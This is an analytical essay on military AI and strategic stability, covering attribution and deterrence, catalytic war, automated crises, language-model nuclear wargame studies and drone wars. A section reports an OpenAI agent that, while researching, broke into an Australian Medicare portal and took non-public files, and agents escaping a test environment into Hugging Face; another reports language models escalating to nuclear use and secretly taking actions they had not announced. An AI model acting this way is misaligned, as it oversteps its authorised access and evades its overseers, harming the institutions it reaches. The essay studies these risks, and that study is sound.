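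A defender that can commit in advance to a retaliation policy does better, and all attackers attack less. It should threaten more retaliation after some signals but may benefit from threatening less after ambiguous ones. In an earlier essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues used this reasoning to advise retaliating forcefully when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender with poor attribution can sometimes also deter an attacker by signaling that it can retaliate.

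In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always reduces attacks. Baliga and colleagues think this gives some support to the spirit of the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against devastating non-nuclear attacks, including cyberattacks. This result needs more caution because the game ends once the defender has retaliated. A nuclear state punished for something it did not do would have to decide whether to strike back, and the model reduces that danger to a fixed penalty for making a mistake.

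### What changes when AI does the attacking

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI-enabled cyberattacks well. There are many possible attackers, the evidence is uncertain, and victims miss some intrusions. States also differ in how much they fear retaliation in kind, since a country with few computers has less to lose.

The model's assumption that attackers know how well the defender detects attacks fits military AI less well. AI changes both attack and detection within months, so each side is probably guessing how well detection works. The model also applies to several simultaneous attacks only if the evidence about each is independent. If different clients use the same open-weight AI system for a hundred intrusions, an investigator who misreads the system's typical behavior may misread all hundred.

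Two other assumptions matter more for war. The model assumes that every attack is somebody's decision and that no attacker cares whether the victim punishes somebody else. A third party that wants the victim to punish somebody else violates the second assumption, and quick retaliation can encourage it to attack. Suppose this attacker gains 5 if the victim retaliates against the wrong state and loses 10 if the victim retaliates against the attacker. If the chances are 50% and 10%, attacking is worth 2.5 - 1, or 1.5. If the victim refuses to act on ambiguous evidence, and the chance of hitting the wrong state drops to 10% while the attacker's own risk stays the same, attacking is worth -0.5, so restraint would deter the attack.

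### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two states set off, deliberately or not, by a third party. An accidental war can start without a third party, through a malfunction or mistake inside the two states' own forces. In a false-flag attack, one state makes its attack look like another's, usually to escape blame. Such an attack may cause a catalytic war, but most have not. American officials said Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in a cyberattack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, but no war followed.

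A third party can also set two states against each other without attacking either. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, by James Johnson for the Modern War Institute, opens with a false news report from 2016. The website AWD News claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry then exposed the story as false.

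Johnson argues more broadly that non-nuclear states or non-state groups might use AI to cause a nuclear war between others, according to the Arms Control Association's review of his book *AI and the Bomb*. In a talk summarized in NSI's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), he named information overload and the low barrier to entry for third parties among the factors that could lead to an accidental nuclear war. The talk thus groups accident with provocation, though the two need different remedies, because a government can make its own systems more reliable but can't stop a third party from forging evidence.

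The 2016 episode is weak evidence for so large a danger. It involved a crude fake and no modern AI, it ended with a tweet, and Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis that the story could have made worse. But it does show that a minister of a nuclear state would respond publicly to a nuclear threat before anyone had confirmed it was real.

Few governments would want a nuclear war between others, because fallout and economic collapse would reach them as well. It is easier to imagine a government provoking one by mistake. A mid-sized state might stage an incident to get its protector to take a harder line against a neighbor, and the incident could go further than it planned. The spread of military AI increases the number of states that could stage such an incident, though far fewer have a motive.

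### Malfunction or attack

States may also have trouble telling whether anyone attacked at all. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 29, 2026), a study Britain's Foreign Office commissioned from RAND Europe, analyzes five scenarios in which an adversary disrupts, denies or manipulates AI systems in armed forces and critical infrastructure. Most research on AI and stability instead covers what happens when the systems work.

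AI systems are fragile and can fail without being attacked, and RAND finds that the difficulty of telling a malfunction from a deliberate attack creates room for miscalculation and mistrust. Non-state groups can use the same methods of attack, which makes attribution even harder. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command links, an attack meant for conventional forces could accidentally hit nuclear ones. These scenarios illustrate possible failures and don't indicate how often they would occur.

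How officers interpret a failure depends heavily on what they already expect. Suppose an AI system that tracks aircraft has a 2% chance of breaking down by itself in a given week, and an enemy has a 0.5% chance of disabling it. If the system fails, there is a 20% chance that an attack caused it. If officers in a crisis raise their estimate of the enemy's chance to 8%, the same failure looks 80% likely to be the result of an attack, with no new evidence from the system.

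A state can also mistake a cyberattack for a malfunction. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by insiders. Baliga and colleagues note that European security researchers eventually found the worm. A threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker that can imitate a malfunction this well.

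RAND also finds that a state's AI may weaken its deterrent merely because others think the AI is vulnerable. For example, an ally that doubts whether Britain's systems would work under attack has reason to doubt British promises. Britain could disprove the doubt by demonstrating its defenses, but this would help an attacker study them.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

An incident in 2026 showed that an attack can happen without anyone deciding to launch it. On June 19, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The company says its models "took actions we did not intend", and neither it nor the Australian government has found evidence that the agent reached patient records.

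Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
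| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| September 24 | The public learns of it | 97 |

Government systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI attributed its four weeks of silence after August 12 to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. In early September the defense minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the government received any formal notice. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so a truthful explanation that took this long would have arrived after it ended.

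OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. This was part of the reason OpenAI began the review in which it found the Medicare intrusion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reported that investigators were checking three more Australian systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misaligned behavior by its agents, though these were not necessarily intrusions.

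Australia is an American ally, the files were harmless, and nobody considered retaliation, so the episode is weak evidence of how enemies would behave. If a similar agent had entered a Chinese defense network during a standoff with the United States over Taiwan, accurate forensics could have made things worse. Investigators would have correctly traced the intrusion to an American company's agent, but they could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Washington had ordered it. An American denial would have sounded the same as a guilty government's. Guilty governments could also learn to blame their own operations on stray agents.

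In the model, stray agents are an extra suspect that threats of retaliation cannot deter. If they cause as many intrusions as states A and B combined, and leave A's trace as rarely as B does, the probability that A is guilty when its trace is found falls from 80% to 57%, which gives A more freedom to attack.

Governments can still threaten the companies that run the agents, since that requires knowing only whose agent it was. Australia's review of the incident made 18 recommendations, including an offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The threat is currently weak. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, and the police opened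 no investigation. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that for now companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such intrusions, although OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

### How far politics and forensics narrow the list

The calculation with eight equally likely suspects understates how well a victim can identify the attacker in most real attacks, because suspects are seldom equally likely. A serious attack usually serves somebody's purpose in a well-known dispute. If the dispute alone makes it 50% likely that A is guilty, and the other seven suspects share the rest, the trace raises that probability to 80%, the same as with two equally likely suspects. When soldiers without insignia entered Ukraine in March 2014, Russia denied involvement at first, but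 the setting left few other suspects.

Political context can also mislead investigators by making a wrong attribution more convincing. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, somebody broke into Pentagon computers by way of Abu Dhabi. Investigators suspected Iraq, and the government even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

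An attacker can also deliberately imitate another state. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate states that are already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to identify, because others are quick to suspect such states. Suppose context alone makes it 50% likely that state A is responsible for an attack. If imitators raise the chance of finding A's trace on somebody else's attack from 0.2 to 0.5, finding the trace raises the probability that A is responsible only to 62%. The American government was reluctant to punish China for Titan Rain, a series of intrusions traced to Chinese addresses. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that the culprits could have been rogue Chinese civilians or another country posing as China.

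AI may improve forensics by comparing code and network records faster than human analysts can. The Medicare case is somewhat encouraging, because OpenAI found the intrusion by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and there was then no doubt about whose agent was responsible. But this worked because the agent ran on the developer's own systems, which kept records. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no such records with anyone else. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) still lists attribution among the unsolved research problems for systems of interacting agents.

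Attribution works much better over months than over hours. Slow attribution may be enough to deter the theft of aircraft designs, since a victim can impose sanctions a year later, but it is not enough to deter an attack on a warning network during a crisis, when commanders may have to decide before investigators have finished. Denial has an advantage then, because a backup communications link works even against an unidentified attacker. RAND recommends that governments prepare such fallbacks for military AI and nuclear command systems, alongside agreed red lines and ways to contact an adversary.

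## Crises run at machine speed

Investigators can take months to trace an attack, but leaders in a crisis may have only minutes to respond to one. Military AI could leave them even less time to decide, give them a false warning or bad advice, or carry out a threat they would rather drop. Writers often group these dangers together. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, for example, lists "flash wars", brittle AI recommendations and fast autonomous weapons in a single passage. But the dangers lead to war in different ways, and they do not all grow to the same degree as more states acquire military AI.

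### Less time to decide

The usual worry about speed runs as follows:

1. One side fits its air defenses, drones or cyber tools with software that reacts in seconds.
2. Its rival cannot keep up if a person has to approve each response, so it lets its own software respond.
3. The two sets of software trade blows faster than officers can follow.
4. By the time political leaders learn what has happened, they are no longer dealing with an incident but with a war.

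According to the think tank CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS adds that people might lose control over how such a war ends. The standard civilian example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that the market recovered, but nobody could undo the use of a nuclear weapon.

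The first three steps are plausible for missile defense and cyber defense, where people are already too slow. The fourth is weaker because it requires governments to authorize their software to attack targets important enough to start a war. A state can automate the defense of its ships without automating attacks on enemy bases.

AI can also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to arrive. Radar needs two minutes to detect it, analysts need three to identify it, and an order to retaliate takes one to send. That leaves the leader four minutes. Software that identifies the missile in half a minute raises that to six and a half. This is the optimists' case for AI in early warning, and it is correct as long as nobody takes the added time away. If a rival fields a missile that arrives in six minutes, the leader has only two and a half minutes, even with the software.

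Time pressure gets worse as more states hold military AI, but only up to a point. A new rivalry in Asia doesn't shorten a missile's flight from Russia to the United States. But a state with several rivals has to prepare for the fastest. If two rivals leave it ten minutes to respond and a third leaves it four, it needs forces that can respond in four, and the other two rivals will also see those forces on alert. A fourth rival that leaves it eight minutes would not shorten that time further. States that newly acquire military AI also tend to have enemies on their borders, and a cruise missile flying at 3,000 km/h covers 300 km in six minutes.

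### A wargame with automated forces

In 2020 RAND published the results of a wargame in which China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, all with many autonomous systems. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the main moves:

1. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's AI decision-support system. The carrier was so old-fashioned that this had little effect.
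2. Japan and the United States exercised near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses on full automatic. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, which caused the first deaths.
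6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew. The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers in retaliation.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems caused unintended escalation in the game. But hours or days could have passed between moves in this sequence, so speed's role is hard to see. Two other causes explain the escalation better. The Americans could not interpret a move that software had recommended, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk.

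The more useful finding is that the risk of escalation depended on how people and machines divided the work. Escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, which was roughly the American and Japanese arrangement, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. The drawback of the safer arrangement was that it left China to choose when to escalate.

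Mid-sized holders may drift toward the dangerous mix because software is cheap to copy and fleets are expensive to replace. A navy could have AI advisers years before it has uncrewed ships. But RAND called the work exploratory, and the evidence for the danger comes from one game, which other players with the same forces might have ended at the third move.

### When nobody is aboard

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has tested whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional state shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Some teams lost a drone and the others lost a crewed plane, but the scenarios were otherwise identical. None of the drone teams proposed retaliatory strikes, and all the others did, according to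 the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*. If the seven teams split four and three, chance alone would produce this result about once in 35 tries. In War on the Rocks, Lin-Greenberg concluded that drones can make crises more stable than crewed aircraft do.

On June 20, 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a wider war.

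The experiment has limits besides its size. The teams responded to a script rather than a live opponent, so the games can't show whether an enemy would see restraint as weakness. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) also asked whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. The same doubt applies to Indian and Pakistani officers, who work under different political pressures.

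Having no crew makes a drone easier to lose, but it also makes sending one a weaker signal. When Lin-Greenberg's players could send either a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed equivalent, some chose the B-2 because its crew showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. RAND's game likewise suggested that crewed systems may deter better.

Lin-Greenberg expects leaders to use drones more readily than crewed aircraft, which would make small clashes more frequent. If shooting down a crewed aircraft has a 50% chance of leading to a strike and shooting down a drone has a 10% chance, drones reduce the number of strikes only if shootdowns become less than five times as common. This difference in risk may also be smaller for mid-sized states, because a state with few drones will reach the point where it can't spare another sooner than the United States would.

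### False warnings and the number of rivals

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right, because sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that retaliation would have been almost certain if he had reported an attack. Nobody can know that, since his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. A chain of people has to believe a false warning before it can start a war.

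AI could affect this chain in opposite ways. It may produce fewer false alarms because it can combine more data than a person can. But automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, may make people less likely to question the alarms that remain. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of a serious false alarm each year, and people act on one in 100. The yearly chance of disaster is then one in 10,000. If AI cuts the alarm rate to 0.2%, but people now act on one alarm in ten, that chance doubles to one in 5,000. Schwartz and Horowitz add that engineers have hardly any real data on nuclear attacks with which to train such a system.

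Bad advice can be harder to notice than a false alarm. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mostly fed it information that fitted their existing view of the United States as aggressive. The program in effect repeated Soviet leaders' own suspicions to them, and these seemed more credible because a computer had calculated the risk. The results contributed to a scare in late 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

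False alarms might become more dangerous as more states hold military AI. To see why, suppose every hostile pair of states has a 1% chance of a serious false alarm each year, and one alarm in 100 leads to war.

| Hostile pairs | At least one serious false alarm in a year | At least one war from a false alarm in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 7% | 3% |
| 10 (five states, all enemies) | 10% | 5% |
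| 28 (eight states, all enemies) | 25% | 13% |

The bottom rows are exaggerated because most states are not enemies. The nine nuclear powers form 36 pairs, but by a rough count only about seven have strong reason to plan for nuclear war with each other: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China.

The calculation also treats alarms as independent, as if a state had a separate warning system for each enemy. Most alarms come from a fault in one state's system, whichever enemy appears to be attacking. If each nuclear power had one system with a 1% yearly chance of a serious false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 9%, however many enemies each had. The danger would then grow with the number of states, which rises much more slowly than the number of pairs. But an alarm may spread. If the United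 States raised its alert level because of a false report about Russia, China might see American forces preparing and raise its own, and India might respond to China.

An alarm's danger depends above all on when it happens. Suppose states spend 5% of the time in a crisis, and alarms are equally common in and out of one. If one alarm in 20 leads to war during a crisis but only one in 1,000 in calm times, nearly three-quarters of the risk of war comes from that 5% of the time. A new holder of military AI therefore adds very little danger if it is peaceful, but a good deal if it has a disputed border and a history of crises.

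### Language models as crisis advisers

A government may also ask a language model what to do, and researchers have begun to test the answers. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, so the study mainly shows where this research began. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could be swayed by small changes to the scenario.

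Payne then ran a longer test in which three newer models played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides predicted what the other would do, then moved at the same time. Each side announced an action but could secretly take a different one. The roughly 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew it was accidental.

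| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are lower-yield and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated its choice. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

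GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline meant that whoever was behind on the last turn would lose for good, but it did not give the models less time to think. The result is therefore closer to evidence about the fear of losing a last chance than about machine speed. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

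Jensen and colleagues used a much larger set of single questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the team put real states in the decision-maker's role. Eight models answered every version five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats rather than use. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

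The gap between these rates and Payne's 95% comes largely from the format. A single question about a crisis gives a model nothing to win, while Payne's game had winners and losers and ran for many turns. His scenarios also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the reckless play came from the instructions.

Such tests can show how an AI adviser responds to a question and whether rewording it changes the answer. They are poor evidence of what a state would do, because ministers fear for their families, argue with one another, and can wait for a second source. No state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945, but almost all of Payne's games involved nuclear use. Payne suggests the human record may partly reflect luck, but his percentages are still not forecasts.

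Nazir and Imtiaz worry that if a simulation favors a preemptive strike in six runs out of ten, planners will use that number in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a count from ten runs may reflect chance as much as the crisis.

If rivals use different models, each will find it harder to guess what advice the other is getting. The language a model reasons in may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If many mid-sized states download the same open-weight model, both sides in a crisis could receive the same bad advice at once. GLM, which belongs to a family of models that any state can download, had the highest rate of nuclear recommendations.

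### Threats that a machine carries out

A nuclear state may find it hard to make others believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz examine one possible solution, which is to give the decision to a computer:

1. A state announces a red line and says that software will launch a nuclear weapon if anyone crosses it.
2. It connects the software to its warning sensors and switches it on.
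3. Its opponent can no longer hope that the leader will lose his nerve, so it has more reason to back down.
4. If the opponent crosses the line anyway, or a sensor wrongly reports that it has, the weapon launches even if the leader has changed his mind.

They tested the third step with British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

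| Respondents | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Belief that Russia would launch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

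The first survey included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, and the later two omitted it to make the test harder. The politicians' answers are puzzling because automation made some of them more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure how likely a machine was to launch, or that an automated threat gave them a better excuse to back down.

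These effects are probably an upper limit, because the survey told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this, and its opponents could suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch. The sample was also small, and nine points among 117 politicians is about ten people. Any explicit nuclear threat also had a drawback for Russia, because it made the public more willing to raise military spending than a vague warning did.

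The danger of such a system depends on what triggers it. The Soviet Perimeter system checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost communication with the leadership. A system meant to deter an intervention has to react to aircraft and conventional missiles, which are far more common in a war than nuclear explosions. If such a system had a 0.1% chance of a mistaken launch each day, the risk over a 30-day crisis would be about 3%.

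In an article about their survey, Schwartz and Horowitz give three reasons why a state might take this step. It may fear an attack that kills its leaders before they can respond, fear a very fast conventional defeat, or already be losing a conventional war. All three apply more to weak nuclear states than to strong ones, so this is the danger that most clearly grows with the number of holders. More states also mean more ways to trigger the system. Software that must respond to NATO's missiles has to tell them apart from everybody else's, and a third party could trigger it deliberately by firing a missile or breaking into the system. If two enemies both automate their threats, nobody on either side can back down at the last moment.

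Schwartz and Horowitz also cite experiments by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, who gave some players a way to hack an opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it went on to launch a nuclear attack. Any automated launch system would be a more tempting target for hackers.

### How far AI has entered nuclear command

Nazir and Imtiaz write that all nine nuclear powers are deploying AI designed to shorten the time between detecting a threat and deciding how to respond. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp give a calmer account, at least of the United States. Updating their 2024 assessment in War on the Rocks (2026), they say that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as protecting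 command networks from hackers. They also see modest progress toward an agreement among nuclear states that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

This makes an automated launch a remote danger for now, but it is less reassuring about the advice AI gives to humans. A tool that spots a false alarm would help, so Johnson is too sweeping when he argues that AI advisers will be fundamentally destabilizing because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. But Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. In a war between nuclear states, the same kind of tool could choose conventional targets that the other side considers part of its nuclear force, even if humans made every nuclear decision.

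### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In May 2025, India and Pakistan became the first nuclear powers to attack each other with large numbers of drones. The crisis began on April 22, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan said it shot down several Indian jets.

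Both sides then turned to drones. India used the Israeli Harop, a successor to the Harpy. An operator watches the Harop's video and picks its target. India said Pakistan sent hundreds of drones in one night, some of them Turkish. India credited part of its defense to Akashteer, a network that automatically combines radar data and passes targets to air defense units. On May 10, India struck Pakistani air bases, including some that probably have nuclear missions, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. The fighting stopped that afternoon.

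Little of this happened at machine speed. India waited 15 days before its first strike, and the fighting then lasted four days. Software may have sped up individual interceptions, but neither government is known to have automated a threat. The crisis grew because governments chose more sensitive targets, first camps, then air defenses, then air bases.

The drones fit both halves of Lin-Greenberg's argument. They let each side strike without risking pilots, and neither government had to answer for dead or captured crews when it lost a drone. But they also kept the exchange going and spread it along much of the border. India said it hit an air defense radar in Lahore in retaliation for Pakistani drone and missile attacks.

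Nazir and Imtiaz report that an Indian officer acknowledged the use of an AI targeting system and claimed that it was 94% accurate. They infer that one strike in 17 may have been wrong, but that rate can't be calculated without knowing what the 94% measures. Suppose the system classifies 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers, and is right about each vehicle 94% of the time. It will flag about nine of the launchers and 59 other vehicles, so only about one in seven flagged vehicles is a launcher. But if people checked every target, the share of strikes that were wrong could have been much lower than 6%. The greater danger in South Asia is that such a system confuses a conventional missile with a nuclear one, because the two can look alike.

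Nazir and Imtiaz also describe a fake, AI-generated recording in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. It circulated within hours of India's strikes on May 10, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. Nazir and Imtiaz think such material could easily have prolonged the war, but they cite no case of either government acting on it. Their essay is an opinion piece based on secondhand reports, so it is better evidence that the fakes existed than that they nearly caused a disaster.

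The fighting ended after the two armies' heads of operations spoke by telephone. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop, though India insists the two sides settled it between themselves. Each government could also tell its public it had won, India by pointing to the damaged air bases and Pakistan by pointing to the downed jets. That gave both a reason to accept the ceasefire before either had to decide whether to attack again.

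## Whether mid-sized holders restrain the great powers

India and Pakistan had their own reasons to stop fighting in May 2025. The spread of military AI would do more for stability if mid-sized holders could make the great powers hold back too. Cai and Zhang think mid-sized holders can do this, partly because cheap drones let them inflict losses on a power that intervenes and partly because some of them control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Events since 2020 have tested both arguments.

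### What would count as restraint

A weapon deters a strong state if the state decides not to attack. If the state attacks but gives up early, the weapon has defeated the attack without preventing it. If it attacks and carries on, the weapon has only made the war more expensive. Writers on cheap drones often call all three outcomes deterrence.

Making each war more damaging to a strong state can even increase the total damage. Suppose the state considers 100 interventions, whose value to it is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and goes ahead whenever the value is greater than the damage it would suffer. If each war does 40 units of damage, it fights 60 wars and suffers 2,400 units in total. If drones raise the damage to 50 units per war, it fights 50 wars, one-sixth fewer, but suffers 2,500 units in total.

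Wars that denial prevents leave little trace, so the wars since 2020 can show how denial fails but not how often it works.

### Drones on the attacking side

In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, and within 44 days it won back much of the land it had lost in 1994. It sent old, uncrewed An-2 biplanes over the front to draw fire from Armenian air defenses and reveal their positions. Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli Harops helped destroy the launchers, which left Armenian tanks and artillery exposed. Cheap drones made this attack easier because Azerbaijan did not have to risk pilots against those defenses.

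Cai and Zhang describe "drone swarms employing AI-driven target recognition" in this war, but there is no good public evidence that the remotely piloted TB2s or any other drones coordinated with one another, as drones in a swarm do.

Russia, the nearest great power, sent about 2,000 peacekeepers after the ceasefire. They were still there in September 2023 but did not stop Azerbaijan from taking the rest of the territory in a day. Azerbaijan's drones may have been one reason, but Russia was also short of troops because of its war in Ukraine and had little wish to quarrel with Azerbaijan or Turkey.

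### Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though Ukraine already had TB2 drones. Moscow expected a short war, and Ukraine had not yet built most of the drones that later made it so hard for Russian vehicles to move near the front. The ability to repel an invasion deters an attacker only if the attacker recognizes it in time. Satellites can photograph fortifications and missile batteries, but they can't show how well an army will use hobby drones and targeting software. A state with these skills may still be attacked because its enemy greatly underestimates its defenses, though the skills help it survive the war.

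Denial worked best in the western Black Sea. Ukraine had almost no navy, but its missiles and explosive sea drones hit so many ships that Russia moved most of its fleet from Crimea to Novorossiysk. Russia left the agreement on Ukrainian grain exports in July 2023, and within months cargo ships were sailing from Odesa without Russia's consent. Russia gave up trying to blockade the coast with warships and bombed the ports instead.

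In the air, Russia and Ukraine have each responded to higher costs by finding cheaper weapons. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* estimates that Russia launched over 10,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in less than six weeks in early 2026. These long-range drones crash into their targets. Dara Massicot told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) that Ukraine stops them with aircraft, helicopters, jamming, guns and interceptor drones. The online publication Broad Horizon says an interceptor drone costs $1,000–2,500 and that such drones account for over 70% of the Shaheds destroyed, though that share is hard to verify. Ukraine also launched more than 2,000 missiles and drones at Russia in April 2026, by one estimate in CEPA's *One Year On, Ukraine's Airfield Blitz Still Echoes*. Both states are still fighting, although the war has cost them far more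 than they expected.

### The Red Sea

From November 2023, Yemen's Houthi forces attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with missiles, drones and explosive boats. Cai and Zhang use this case to show the imbalance in costs, citing a news story that compared a $2 million American missile with a $2,000 drone. The imbalance did not deter the United States, which began bombing Yemen in January 2024 and started a much heavier campaign in March 2025.

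That campaign ended after seven weeks, when Oman arranged a truce in which the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone and the United States stopped bombing. American forces had spent over $1 billion in the first month and lost at least seven Reaper drones, and American newspapers reported that this was one reason President Trump lost patience. This is the clearest recent case of cheap weapons helping to make a great power give up. But the truce did not cover other countries' ships, and the Houthis sank two in July 2025.

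The Houthis did not deter Saudi Arabia either. AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a digest of press reports, records that in November 2026 the Saudi-led coalition bombed dozens of Houthi positions, including the port of Ras Isa. The Houthis responded by threatening Saudi ports.

### Iran in 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, although Iran had one of the largest missile and drone arsenals in the region. Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran and used them in the opening attack on air defenses and missile launchers. As in Nagorno-Karabakh, small drones helped the side that struck first.

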